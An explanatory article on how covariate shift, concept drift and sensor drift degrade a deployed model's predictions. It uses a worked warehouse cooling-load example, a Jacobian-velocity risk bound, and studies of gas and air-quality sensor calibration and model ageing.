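# How shifts in sensor readings make a model's predictions less reliable, and how a prediction endpoint should disclose them

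## Sensor readings, predictions and the ways a temperature reading can change

A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. Many models in factories and buildings use sensor readings to predict things like equipment wear, product quality or energy use. Such a model is reliable only for readings like those it was fitted to. Readings change when the weather changes or a thermometer ages, but the model keeps computing predictions in the same way. Statisticians study this problem as "distribution shift", and measurement scientists study part of it as "drift". The two fields use overlapping terms for different things, so people can easily apply the wrong remedy to a shifted reading.

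### From the thermometer to the caller

Take a warehouse whose cooling load, the heat that its cooling plant has to remove, depends on the outdoor temperature T. Up to 18 °C the load is 20 kW, and each degree above that adds 3 kW:

load = 20 + 3 × max(0, T − 18)

At 27 °C the load is therefore 47 kW. The warehouse staff have 1,200 hourly rows, each pairing an outdoor temperature reading with that hour's load, but they don't have this formula. The readings have a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. An operator fitted a model to these rows and put it behind an endpoint, a network address where a program sends inputs and receives the model's prediction.

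A thermometer on the outside wall turns temperature into an electrical signal, and a conversion formula in the device turns the signal into degrees. A logging program stores the hour's value, 27.0, as a feature (one input to a model). The warehouse's control program (the caller) sends that feature to the endpoint. The endpoint checks that the request contains a number in the right field, runs the model and returns a prediction, say 47 kW. The control program then starts enough chillers to remove 47 kW of heat.

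The caller has only the reading it sent and the prediction it received. It can't see the 1,200 rows or their dates, so it can't tell how few of them record a temperature as high as this one (about ten, if the readings follow a bell curve). The operator has that information but has never seen the thermometer. Only the warehouse staff can find out whether it hangs in the shade and when somebody last checked it. Because neither side knows enough to judge the prediction alone, the endpoint's response should include a trust explanation, which states how far to rely on the prediction and why.

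### Inputs, relation and instrument

The training distribution is how often each temperature occurs in the 1,200 readings used to fit the model. Statisticians write P(X) for the distribution of the inputs and P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", for the distribution of outcomes at a given input. For the warehouse, P(X) describes how often the thermometer shows each temperature, and P(Y|X) describes how often each load occurs at a given reading.

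Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. A July full of hours at 27 °C is an example, since the warehouse needs 47 kW at 27 °C whether such hours are rare or common. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls covariate shift the natural assumption where the input causes the outcome. Outdoor temperature causes cooling load, but the model's input is the thermometer reading, which in this warehouse is only another effect of the temperature and does not affect the load. The assumption therefore holds only while the relationship between the reading and the actual temperature stays the same.

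Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Suppose that a new loading door lets in more warm air, so that each degree above 18 °C now adds 4 kW to the load. The model is then wrong even though the thermometer is accurate and the weather is ordinary, and the change can't be detected from the readings alone. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), which compares drifts with different origins, reports that a change on the outcome side can lower accuracy while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Detecting such a change requires labels, which are the true outcomes, in this case the plant's actual loads.

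Authors do not agree on these names. *CaDrift* (2026), which describes a generator of artificial data streams, uses "concept drift" for any change in the arriving data and treats covariate shift as its "virtual" form. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (Jourdan, Sen and colleagues, 2021) likewise uses the term for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) notes the inconsistent usage and reserves "dataset shift" for cases where both P(X) and P(Y|X) change. The narrow sense of concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, is more useful for an endpoint because a changed relation and changed inputs call for different repairs.

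Sensor drift is a change in an instrument's response, so that the same conditions give a different reading. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines it more strictly in its international vocabulary of measurement (VIM). The entry *VIM3 4.21 instrumental drift* covers only continuous or incremental change that comes from the instrument's own properties, and it excludes changes in the measured quantity and in any recognized outside influence. A replacement thermometer with a built-in offset doesn't meet this definition, though its effect on a model is the same. *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* (Zheng and Paiva, 2021) uses a broader definition that includes variations due to temperature and humidity. This usage is common in machine learning, but it groups changes in the instrument with effects of its environment, which a technician would treat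 differently.

In statistical terms sensor drift is an awkward case. If the thermometer reads b degrees high, the load at a displayed reading r is

load = 20 + 3 × max(0, r − b − 18)

With b = 2, the load starts to climb at a displayed 20 °C instead of 18 °C. All the readings have moved up by 2 °C, which changes P(X), and each warm reading now goes with a different load, which changes P(Y|X). The warehouse still needs the same amount of cooling at each true temperature. An analyst with only the readings and loads would diagnose a dataset shift and might well retrain the model, although subtracting 2 °C from each reading would fix the problem.

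### Three causes of a reading of 27 °C

An outdoor thermometer may read 27 °C because the air is at 27 °C. The air may also be at 25 °C and the thermometer may read 2 °C high, or the afternoon sun may have heated the thermometer's electronics, which adds 2 °C until the evening. In all three cases the endpoint receives 27.0 and returns the same prediction, although the true load is 47 kW when the air is at 27 °C and 41 kW when it is at 25 °C.

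| Cause | What has changed | What still holds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer weather | How often warm hours occur | The load at each reading | New training rows from warm hours |
| Biased thermometer | The reading at a given temperature | The load at each true temperature | Recalibration of the thermometer |
| Heat acting on a sensor's response | The reading, by an amount that depends on the heat | The load at each true temperature, and the pattern of the disturbance | Compensation for the measured heat |

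A thermometer can apparently be within its tolerance and still have an error large enough to be mistaken for a real change in the weather. In 2017 the airport at Lihue, on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, logged one heat record after another. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Defective sensor may be reporting Kauai heat wave* (2017), a forecaster grew suspicious because so many records came from one station in so short a time. A technician found the sensor reading a little high, though within its tolerance of 2 degrees, and decided to replace it anyway.

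Collecting more readings may not show why they have changed. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) describes a case where a sensor's reading equals the true outcome plus random noise. The outcome and noise both have mean zero and equal variance. Later, the readings average 2. If the sensor still responds to the outcome as before, the outcome must now average 2. If instead the old rule for predicting the outcome from the reading still holds (the covariate-shift assumption), the outcome averages only 1. Both explanations imply exactly the same distribution of readings, but their predictions differ by 1 at every reading. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as measurements from a reference instrument or some true outcomes.

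When the weather is the cause, the model has too few warm hours in its training data, and the remedy is to add rows from such hours with their measured loads. Covariate shift can need this repair even though the relation between inputs and load has not changed. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), a case study from 3D printing, points out that a shift in inputs can expose errors that a model had all along outside its training range. Retraining sometimes adds little, however. In Oda's *What Changed?* (2026), retraining on an artificial data stream whose inputs shifted while the relation held used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896, compared with a rise from 0.604 to 0.862 on a stream whose underlying rule changed. But Oda's old model was still correct on the shifted inputs, and a model with about ten rows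 at 27 °C or above may not be. Oda's scheme does prescribe collecting data where old and new inputs barely overlap.

A biased thermometer calls for work on the thermometer. JCGM (2012) defines calibration in two steps: compare the instrument's indications with known standards, then use the comparison to turn later indications into measurement results. (Oda's table of remedies also contains the word "recalibrate", but there it refers to the model's decision threshold.) For many sensors the response is close to a straight line. Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Those Who Drift Are Lost*, write it as

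signal = baseline + sensitivity × true value

and treat drift as a change in the two coefficients. A thermometer that is 2 °C high at every temperature has a shifted baseline. If the sensitivity has moved, the error grows or shrinks with the temperature, and a check at one known temperature cannot separate the two faults. Two known temperatures generally can. Machine learning inside the thermometer complicates this further, since, as Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, points out, two thermometers with learned calibration can each pass the usual accuracy tests and still disagree by an amount that varies with temperature.

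Retraining on the biased readings would also work until somebody repaired the thermometer. The model would learn that the load starts to rise at a displayed 20 °C, so after the repair its predictions would be 6 kW too low on warm days. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) describes the better course in a thought experiment. A model's errors rise after a sensor is replaced, a check reveals a constant offset in the new sensor, and correcting the offset brings the errors back to normal without changing the model.

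Metrologists call heat that acts on a sensor's response an influence quantity. JCGM's *VIM3 2.52 influence quantity* gives the example of a micrometer measuring a rod, where the micrometer's own temperature affects the result but is not the quantity being measured. This problem is more familiar in other sensors than in thermometers. Gas sensors respond to temperature as well as to gas, and Hurst and colleagues mention a humidity sensor whose output changes as the air warms even though the humidity has not changed. If the warehouse model took humidity as a second feature, a hot day could corrupt that feature while the temperature reading stayed accurate.

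Compensation means measuring the disturbing temperature and removing its estimated effect from the reading. A model can do some of this itself if it receives both values. Choi uses weather as context alongside readings from low-cost air-quality sensors, because the same readings can correspond to different pollutant concentrations in different weather. On synthetic data, this produced prediction ranges about 8% narrower than those from a method that pooled all contexts, and they contained about the same share of true outcomes. Compensation depends on a stable relationship between temperature and the reading, however, and this can change as a sensor ages. Hurst and colleagues estimate how dissolved-oxygen sensors drift between calibrations. This cut the mean squared error by more than 20% on average and by up to 90%, but they still consider calibration the only real solution.

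A correction meant for one cause of changed readings can make predictions worse when the cause is different. Zheng and Paiva tried a crude correction on 16 gas sensors that had drifted over 36 months. They shifted each later batch of data so that its average matched that of the original data. Accuracy held at 70–75% for about 18 months and then fell. In the warehouse, during a real heat wave with readings averaging 27 °C, the same correction would subtract 12 °C from each reading, and the model would predict the load of a mild spring day.

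A single fault can cause both sensor drift and concept drift. Some buildings have an economizer, which uses the outdoor thermometer's reading to control how much outside air the cooling system draws in. In *Analysis of thermal environment and energy performance*, Kim, Lee and colleagues simulated such a system with a thermometer that read too high or too low and compared the energy use of its cooling coil and chiller. In a system like this, a biased reading can change the real load as well as the model's input.

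### Abrupt, gradual and seasonal change

*CaDrift* sorts changes by their course over time. An abrupt change happens in a single step. An incremental change adds a little at every step, which is what most people mean by "gradual". *CaDrift* uses "gradual" only for a period in which old and new conditions alternate before the new ones take over, as warm and cool days do in May. A recurrent change brings back earlier conditions, and the standard example is the seasons.

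How a reading changes over time is only a weak clue to why it changed. Sensors mostly age slowly, but Zheng and Paiva note that they can also drift abruptly, and a heat wave can arrive overnight. Replacing a faulty sensor can also make readings jump. In July 2020, the thermometer at Albany International Airport was found to have been reading a degree too warm. *Albany airport needs more accurate thermometer*, in The Altamont Enterprise, describes an apparent "cooling" in the station's records from August, after the thermometer was replaced. A model trained on the old thermometer's readings would have started receiving shifted inputs when the accurate replacement came into use.

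Seasonal change differs in that the old conditions return. Twelve hundred hours is only fifty days of data, so a warehouse model fitted to one spring will receive readings unlike its training data in summer, and readings like the training data again the following April. An operator who discards the spring rows in July will lose data that would be useful when spring returns. A seasonal pattern can also come from a sensor error, because an error caused by heat in the electronics returns every summer.

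### Why no error message appears

A shifted temperature reading causes no software error, because every operation still completes. An endpoint may reject a missing field, text or a temperature of 270 °C, but 27.0 passes any sensible check, and the model calculates a load from it as it would from any other number. Replacing a sensor may not trigger an alarm either. *TabFSBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that use tabular data, gives an example in which new sensors replace failed ones, and the distribution of the data shifts while the number of features stays the same.

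Jourdan and colleagues describe applications that fail without raising an alarm as "silently failing". They trained seven classifiers on gas-sensor data from the first ten months of a 36-month recording and tested them on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply for all seven. For most of them, the stated confidence matched the share of correct answers at the start but not later, so a confidence score in the response would have been a poor way to warn of the drop in accuracy.

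The true outcome does reveal the failure, but it often comes late or not at all. Zheng and Paiva assume that networked sensors get no true values after their initial calibration. The warehouse's plant, by contrast, can record the actual load an hour later. But the endpoint's operator learns of a bad prediction only if somebody stores the predicted and actual loads together and sends them back.

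## How a temperature shift becomes prediction error

In the warehouse, the prediction error from a shifted reading can range from zero to more than 30 kW. It depends on how far the readings have moved and how steeply the model's predictions change with them. When the weather itself has changed, the error also depends on how steeply the true load rises with temperature.

### A straight line fitted to a bent curve

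Suppose that the operator chose the simplest model, a straight line, and that the 1,200 temperatures follow a bell curve. The line with the smallest squared error on those rows is

prediction = 22.5 + 0.82 × (T − 15)

The 22.5 kW is the average load in the training data. When the inputs follow a bell curve, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the average slope of the true curve. About 27.4% of the rows lie above 18 °C, where each extra degree adds 3 kW. In the other rows, an extra degree adds nothing, so the average slope is 0.274 × 3 ≈ 0.82 kW per degree.

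At 25 °C the line predicts about 31 kW, but the true load is 41 kW. At 35 °C it predicts about 39 kW, but the true load is 71 kW. A control program acting on the 35 °C prediction would start little more than half the cooling the warehouse needs. The line and the true curve cross at about 20 °C, and each degree above that widens the gap by 2.2 kW.

The operator would not detect this with a routine test. The line's typical (root-mean-square) error on the training rows is about 4 kW. It would be much the same on rows held back at random from the same fifty days, since only about 2% of those rows are above 25 °C.

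This is a pure covariate shift, and it causes errors because a straight-line model can't follow a curved relation. A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation, and misspecified otherwise. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) defines this distinction formally. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the classical result that, for well-specified models, ordinary fitting with enough data still converges on the truth when the inputs shift, provided that the shift is well behaved. For a misspecified model, the best fit depends on how the inputs are distributed. If the same warehouse had supplied rows with a mean of 25 °C and the same spread, the best line would have had a slope of 2.76 instead of 0.82.

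A model with one adjustable bend would be well-specified here, and fitting it to the original rows could have recovered the right formula. Energy forecasters build such bends into their models. For example, the Texas model in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) has a turning point between heating and cooling at 18.5 °C.

### A tree repeats its hottest rows

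A regression tree divides the temperature range into intervals, called leaves. *Buffer-Parameterized Machine Learning Surrogate Models for Cross-Technology Signal Integrity Analysis and Optimization* (2026) explains that the tree's prediction everywhere in a leaf is the average outcome of the training rows there. Suppose each leaf of the warehouse tree holds ten rows. The hottest leaf then starts at about 27 °C and its rows have an average load of about 52 kW, so the tree predicts about 52 kW at 28 °C, at 35 °C and at 45 °C.

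| Outdoor temperature | True load | Straight line | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 20 kW | 18 kW | 20 kW |
| 20 °C | 26 kW | 27 kW | 26 kW |
| 25 °C | 41 kW | 31 kW | 42 kW |
| 30 °C | 56 kW | 35 kW | 52 kW |
| 35 °C | 71 kW | 39 kW | 52 kW |

The tree predicts well at 25 °C because the training data include a few rows from around that temperature. Beyond its last leaf boundary, its prediction stops rising, so its error grows by the full 3 kW per degree. The line's error grows by only 2.2 kW per degree, but it starts out so much larger that the tree would remain more accurate until about 51 °C.

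Combining many trees doesn't remove the problem. A random forest averages training outcomes, so its predictions can't fall outside their range. *SpectraSensML Software* (2026) treats this limit as critical for models that estimate temperature. Boosted trees add up many small corrections, but each correction is also constant beyond its last split. Tree ensembles are the standard tool in solar forecasting, and *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) counts this problem as their main weakness.

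*Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports a case in which one input reached 15.3 on the most stressful day in the test data, when its maximum in training had been 7.5. The usual score for such predictions is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average outcome, and negative for anything worse. XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, scored −12.46 on one target and −113.44 on another, although it was the strongest model for other targets.

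Trees can still perform well on hot data. Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *FLUXtrapolation*, tested models that predict exchanges between ecosystems and the air, such as evaporation, from weather and satellite data. For evaporation, the best model's median error was 3.9 in later years at familiar sites, 4.7 at randomly chosen new sites and 5.6 at new sites that were the 40 hottest of 207. At those hottest sites, boosted trees had the smallest hourly error at the 90th percentile of sites (8.4, compared with 9 for a neural network and 10 for a linear model). This is probably because a site that is hot on average still has many hours within the training range. Fries and colleagues also found that the relation between inputs and evaporation differed at the hot sites, so warmer inputs alone don't explain the whole rise in error.

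A prediction made at a high temperature is therefore not necessarily bad. In *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026), the average error of California load forecasts was only 3.4% higher above 30 °C. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), the error, scaled against a simple reference forecast, fell from about 0.84 on days below 15 °C to about 0.48 on days above 35 °C, probably because households switch heaters on and off irregularly, while their summer demand is steadier.

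### A thermometer that reads 2 °C high

Suppose the endpoint's model has learned the true formula exactly, but the thermometer reads 2 °C high. When the air is at 25 °C, the prediction is 6 kW too high. When the air is at 10 °C, the thermometer shows 12 °C and the model still correctly predicts 20 kW. As the air warms from 16 °C to 18 °C, the error grows from zero to 6 kW, because the thermometer reading passes the bend in the formula before the air temperature does.

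Wherever the model's curve is straight, the change in its prediction is simply

change in prediction = slope of the model × offset of the thermometer

For the straight-line model this is 0.82 × 2, or 1.6 kW, at every temperature. At 25 °C the faulty thermometer makes that model slightly more accurate, raising its prediction from 31 kW to 32 kW when the true load is 41 kW. At 35 °C the offset doesn't change the tree's prediction, which is still 19 kW too low. A flat prediction isn't affected by a faulty sensor, but it also doesn't adjust when the weather and the load have really changed.

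### The Jacobian-velocity bound

Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, gives this dependence on movement and steepness an exact form. The setting is a model that nobody updates while its inputs keep moving. Its risk, r(t), is the expected loss at time t, where the loss could be the absolute error in kW. The theorem limits how much that risk can vary over the period of use:

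Var(r) ≤ (β² × H / π²) × ∫₀ᴴ E‖J(X_t) Ẋ_t‖² dt

- H is the length of the period. (Landers writes T, which stands for temperature here.)
- Var(r) is the variance of the risk over that period, which Landers calls volatility.
- X_t is the vector of inputs at time t, and Ẋ_t is its velocity, the rate at which each input is changing.
- J(X_t) is the Jacobian, the model's slope with respect to each input. Multiplied by the velocity, it gives the rate at which the model's output is changing.
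- ‖ ‖² is the squared size of that rate, and E averages it over the possible paths of the inputs.
- β is a constant that converts a change in the model's output into the largest change in the loss that it can cause.

For example, if the air stays at 25 °C while a thermometer's reading drifts evenly from 25 °C to 27 °C over 100 days, the velocity is 0.02 °C per day. The correct model's slope is 3 kW per degree, so the product is 0.06 kW per day. With absolute error as the loss, β is 1 and the right-hand side of the bound is 3.65 kW². The actual error rises steadily from 0 to 6 kW, so its variance is 3 kW², which is within the bound. If the air stays at 10 °C instead, the model's slope is zero, and both sides of the bound are zero.

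The proof starts from Wirtinger's inequality, which bounds the variance of r by H/π² times the integral of its squared rate of change. So r can vary widely over a fixed period only if it changes quickly at some point. The proof then uses the chain rule to write r's rate of change as the slope of the loss times the velocity of the inputs. Finally, it replaces the change in the loss with β times the change in the model's output.

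Each step needs an assumption. The inputs have to move continuously with a finite average squared speed, which rules out the jump when somebody replaces a sensor. The loss has to follow the chain rule along the path. A tree violates this wherever its output jumps between leaves, but a bend like the one at 18 °C is fine as long as the readings spend no time exactly at it. The most demanding assumption is that the loss never changes more than β times as fast as the model's output, which Landers points out covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee.

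The bound also applies to changes in the risk, not to its level. For example, a model that is always wrong by 10 kW has a volatility of zero.

In warm weather the assumption about β tends to fail, because the true load moves along with the temperature. Landers handles this with a remainder term, q_t, for changes in the loss that do not come from the model's output:

Var(r) ≤ (H / π²) × ∫₀ᴴ E[(β‖J(X_t) Ẋ_t‖ + q_t)²] dt

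As the air warms from 30 °C to 31 °C, the straight line's prediction rises by 0.82 kW and the true load by 3 kW, so the error grows by 2.18 kW. The 0.82 kW comes from the model's slope, and the 3 kW is part of the remainder. The tree's slope at 35 °C is zero, so the whole 3 kW per degree is in the remainder. The simple bound is therefore a better guide to a drifting thermometer, whose reading changes while the true load stays the same, than to a heat wave. Neither version covers a new loading door, since both assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed over time.

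Landers tested whether the bound needs the remainder, using artificial data with a single input that moved steadily from 0 to 2. Training penalized the models for steepness in the direction of movement. When the probability of each label did not depend on the input, the penalty cut volatility from 0.0092 to nearly zero. When that probability depended strongly on the input, volatility was 0.0055, even though the models were still nearly flat. In each of 400 runs in which the probability varied with the input, the simple bound failed and the bound with the remainder held.

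### Flattening a gas classifier along its drift

If a model makes errors because its output changes steeply along the path of the drift, training it to be flat in just those directions should help. Landers tested this on a three-year recording from 16 metal-oxide gas sensors, divided into ten chronological batches. A neural network used 128 inputs, eight features per sensor, to tell five gases apart. Landers trained the network on batches 1 and 2 (1,610 observations), used batches 3 to 5 to choose its settings, then froze it and scored it on batches 6 to 10 (8,523 observations).

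Landers found the directions of drift by removing the effect of the known gas concentrations from the first five batches and measuring how the batch averages still moved. This gave four directions out of a possible 128. The accuracy below is averaged over the five gases, with the mean and standard deviation taken over ten random seeds. Volatility is the variance of the network's loss across the later batches.

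| Training | Accuracy on later batches | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.576 ± 0.048 | 0.646 |
| Flattened along the drift only | 0.680 ± 0.013 | 0.340 |
| Flattened equally in all directions | 0.503 ± 0.041 | 0.021 |
| Mostly along the drift, chosen for low loss | 0.660 ± 0.017 | 0.179 |
| Mostly along the drift, chosen for stability | 0.600 ± 0.038 | 0.043 |

Flattening along the drift raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Flattening in every direction made the network very steady but also the least accurate of the five, presumably because it lost some of its response to the gases. The choice of directions mattered here. Landers repeated the training with ten random sets of four directions, and the resulting networks had an average accuracy of 0.574, no better than ordinary training, and all ten were less accurate than the network trained with the estimated directions.

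This is good evidence for the mechanism in one recording. The ± figures come from training on the same data with ten different seeds, so they measure random variation in training, not variation between sets of sensors. Finding the directions required samples of known gas at known concentrations, which few operators have. The mix of concentrations also changed from batch to batch, so some of the drop in accuracy may not come from sensor ageing. The version chosen for low loss recognized only 7.3% of the acetaldehyde samples, which the averages don't show.

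Landers's test on electricity use in Tetouan resembles the warehouse case more closely. The model predicted consumption from temperature, humidity, wind and other inputs. It was trained on data from January to April 2017 and then ran unchanged from July to December. Flattening along directions estimated beforehand cut the mean squared error by more than a third, but so did flattening along a random pair of directions. The benefit of targeting the drift therefore remains unproven for a load driven by weather.

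### Ten months of low-cost air-quality sensors in London

Mercado-Velazquez, Escamilla-Ambrosio and colleagues (2026), in *How Accurate Are Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors?*, tested low-cost sensors at two roadside sites in east London, 1.6 km apart, from April 2025 to February 2026. Each calibration was a model that converted a sensor's signal, usually along with temperature and humidity, into a pollutant concentration. They fitted the calibrations to data from April to October 2025 and applied them unchanged from November to February. They compared the results for nitrogen dioxide and fine particles with measurements from government reference stations. For carbon monoxide and ozone, which those stations don't measure, they used a more expensive sensor at each site as the reference.

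| Pollutant | R² at Mile End Road, November to February | R² at King Edward Memorial Park, November to February |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide | Fell from 0.54 to −1.06 | Fell from 0.56 to −0.28 |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.54 in November, then 0.76 to 0.93 | Fell from 0.79 to 0.23 |
| Fine particles | Between 0.65 and 0.78 | Between 0.42 and 0.74 |
| Ozone | Between −0.86 and 0.78, with changing sign | Negative except in December |

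The nitrogen dioxide calibration stopped working at both sites, and by February it was less accurate than predicting the month's average concentration. The carbon monoxide calibration deteriorated at only one site, and the fine-particle calibration kept working at both. The ozone calibration failed in a different way, fitting the training months closely (R² of at least 0.89) but never working reliably afterwards. Mercado-Velazquez and colleagues suspect that it had learned ozone's usual daily and weather-related pattern instead of the sensor's response to the gas.

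Cold weather is an obvious possible cause, because every test month was colder than any training month. The calibrations included temperature as an input, but they could compensate for it only within the range in the training data. A more expensive nitrogen dioxide sensor followed the ups and downs of the reference about as well as the cheap one, but it was off by 7 to 9 µg/m³ on average. The baseline signal of such a sensor depends on temperature, and the manufacturer corrects it with a fixed table. A poor correction for cold would produce this kind of offset, though the team did not test that explanation.

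Other results suggest that temperature wasn't the only cause. During the same winter, the fine-particle calibration remained intact at both sites, as did the carbon monoxide calibration at Mile End Road. The inability of trees to extrapolate doesn't explain why the nitrogen dioxide calibration failed there, because a linear calibration declined along with the selected boosted-tree model.

In *Limitations of Environmental Extrapolation*, Benjamin, Coffey and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating temperature. They placed two sets of low-cost sensors beside reference instruments in Denver for 104 days in 2024. They sorted the data by temperature, fitted linear calibrations to the coldest, middle or hottest part, and applied each to the rest. For carbon monoxide, the average bias was 0.001 parts per million (ppm) within the training range and 0.079 ppm outside it. For fine particles, it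 rose from 0.041 to 1.41 µg/m³.

Those are large increases from a very small base. For carbon monoxide, unfamiliar temperatures added a bias roughly half the size of the typical error of calibrations fitted to the full range of conditions, which was 0.13 to 0.20 ppm. Unfamiliar pollutant levels caused more bias, averaging 0.232 ppm for carbon monoxide and 5.63 µg/m³ for fine particles. Hot and cold days tend to fall in different months, so sorting by temperature can't completely remove the effect of sensor ageing.

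In Denver, Benjamin and colleagues studied the Alphasense CO-B4, the same sensor model that provided the reference carbon monoxide readings in London, where it ran on its factory calibration. Some of the apparent decline at King Edward Memorial Park may therefore come from the reference sensor.

It is unknown how much of the London decline was due to temperature, because the test months were later as well as colder. The sensors had aged by then, and Mercado-Velazquez and colleagues say their data can't separate ageing from the change of season. They propose extending the record through the following spring. If accuracy returned with the warmer weather, the season would have caused the decline and retraining could fix it; otherwise, ageing would be the more likely cause and the sensors would need replacing.

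## What the time since retraining says about reliability

The London air-quality calibrations were all the same age, yet some failed and others kept working. Age is still the easiest warning for an endpoint to give, because it requires only a date, without labels or statistics. But a deployed model has more than one date, and the most obvious one, the day someone last fitted it, is the least informative.

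### Three dates

Suppose that the warehouse's 1,200 rows run from 20 March to 8 May and that the control program asks for a prediction on 1 August. The model age, counted from the end of the training data, is 85 days. If the operator refitted the model to the same rows on 30 July, perhaps after a software update, the fit would be two days old, but the model age would still be 85 days because the model would have no information from after 8 May. A response that gave only the date of the fit would be accurate but would mislead the caller about how recent the training data is.

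| Date | In the warehouse | What moves it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Last fit | 30 July | Any refitting, even to old rows |
| End of training data | 8 May | Only fitting to newer rows |
| Last sensor calibration | 1 June | A check of the thermometer against known temperatures |

A recent calibration usually makes a sensor's readings more reliable, but it can make the predictions worse if the model was trained on biased readings from before the calibration. The caller therefore needs to know whether the sensor was calibrated before or after the training data ended.

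A caller would learn very little about some newer forecasting models from the date of their last fit, because these models receive recent data with each request. In *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting*, Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) tested two general-purpose models of this kind on the heat loads of two German district-heating networks, without fitting them to either network. Each forecast drew on the previous 12 weeks of loads and temperatures. Given perfect weather forecasts, both models were more accurate over a full year than every model the team had trained for the purpose.

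### Twenty thousand simulated deployments

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied model ageing as a subject of its own in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They define a model's age as the time since it was last trained on "then-current data", so refitting a model to old data doesn't reset its age. Their 32 datasets cover the weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They paired each dataset with four types of model: a penalized linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network.

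For each of the 128 pairs they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and measured the model's error a random number of days later. The result is a ratio:

relative error at age d = (mean squared error d days after training) / (mean squared error at training)

A relative error of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new. The warehouse's straight-line model, for example, has a mean squared error of about 15.6 kW² in the season it was trained on. In a summer with an average of 25 °C and the same spread of temperatures, the mean squared error rises to about 215 kW². The relative error is therefore about 14 on 1 August, when the model is 85 days old. It is back near 1 the following April, at 350 days, if the building hasn't changed.

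Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the pairs, even though they had chosen datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at first (R² of 0.7 to 0.9). The paper sets no threshold for what counts as degradation, so this figure shows that ageing was common but not how severe it was. The error followed several patterns:

- **Gradual.** The error rose no faster than in a straight line, and sometimes fell again.
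- **Sudden.** The model worked well for a long time and then deteriorated steeply. A neural network on the weather data did so after a year of accurate predictions.
- **Widening.** The median error stayed reasonable while the gap between the better and worse cases grew. An operator who watched only the typical error would have missed this.

Some errors also rose and fell every 365 days, even with airport and hospital data that showed no visible seasons. On the weather data, a neural network's error was more seasonal and had higher peaks when the network was trained on three months of data than when it was trained on a full year.

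### Whether drift explains ageing

Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data can trigger ageing but does not entirely explain it. They point to a linear regression whose predictions of Basel's weather stayed equally accurate for several years, despite large seasonal shifts. The neural network that broke down after a year used the same data, training period and test period. This is good evidence that the type of model matters, and that an operator can't infer the loss of accuracy from the drift alone.

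A frozen model is a fixed formula, so its average error stays the same unless the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. If the average error rises with time since retraining, the data have drifted. The change may be in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which a plot of either one alone wouldn't show.

The weather model's stability is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its full year of training data covered every season in the test. A model trained on a single spring would have no similar data for summer or winter.

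Vela and colleagues also argue that training at random dates minimizes the influence of drift. Random dates average out one-off events, but a steady trend adds the same error as a model ages, regardless of when it was trained. If the warehouse's load grew by 2 kW a year, every frozen model's predictions would fall another 2 kW below the actual load with each year since training.

The ratio also mixes staleness with the difficulty of the later period. If next winter's loads are more erratic, a new model will also make larger errors. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which studies clinical risk models, avoids this by comparing an old model with one trained for the same year as the test. In the warehouse example, a straight line refitted to the summer rows would have a typical error of about 2 kW there, against about 15 kW for the spring line. A straight line fits summer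 more easily than spring because most summer hours lie above the bend at 18 °C, so comparing the spring line's summer error with its spring error understates how stale it is.

With this stricter comparison, models still age. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports a widening gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated every month. But a model that ages more slowly can still give a caller worse predictions. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested image classifiers on dated school portraits. A small, simple network had a decay score of 7.1% and an average later accuracy of 62.3%. A larger network decayed faster, with a score of 9.2%, but its average later accuracy was higher, at 70.6%.

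### Old sensors and fresh calibrations

A model trained on sensor data can become outdated while the sensor itself ages. For *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring* (2026), Yun, Ahn and colleagues placed pairs of sensors, one cheap and one more expensive, at five points in a university laboratory from January to July 2026. They trained a model to convert the cheap sensor's readings into those of the more expensive one. For the long-term test, they trained on the first half of the record and divided the last 40% into four consecutive periods.

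Between the first and last of these periods, the typical error rose for all eight models and all five measured quantities. Yun and colleagues' own model degraded least, with error rising by 24.6% for carbon monoxide, 30.6% for humidity, 32.2% for temperature, 37.0% for carbon dioxide and 57.2% for fine particles. The largest rise for any other model was 108.8%. Their model's typical temperature error in a standard test was 2.1 °C, so a 32% rise would add about 0.7 °C, which corresponds to about 2 kW of cooling on a warm day.

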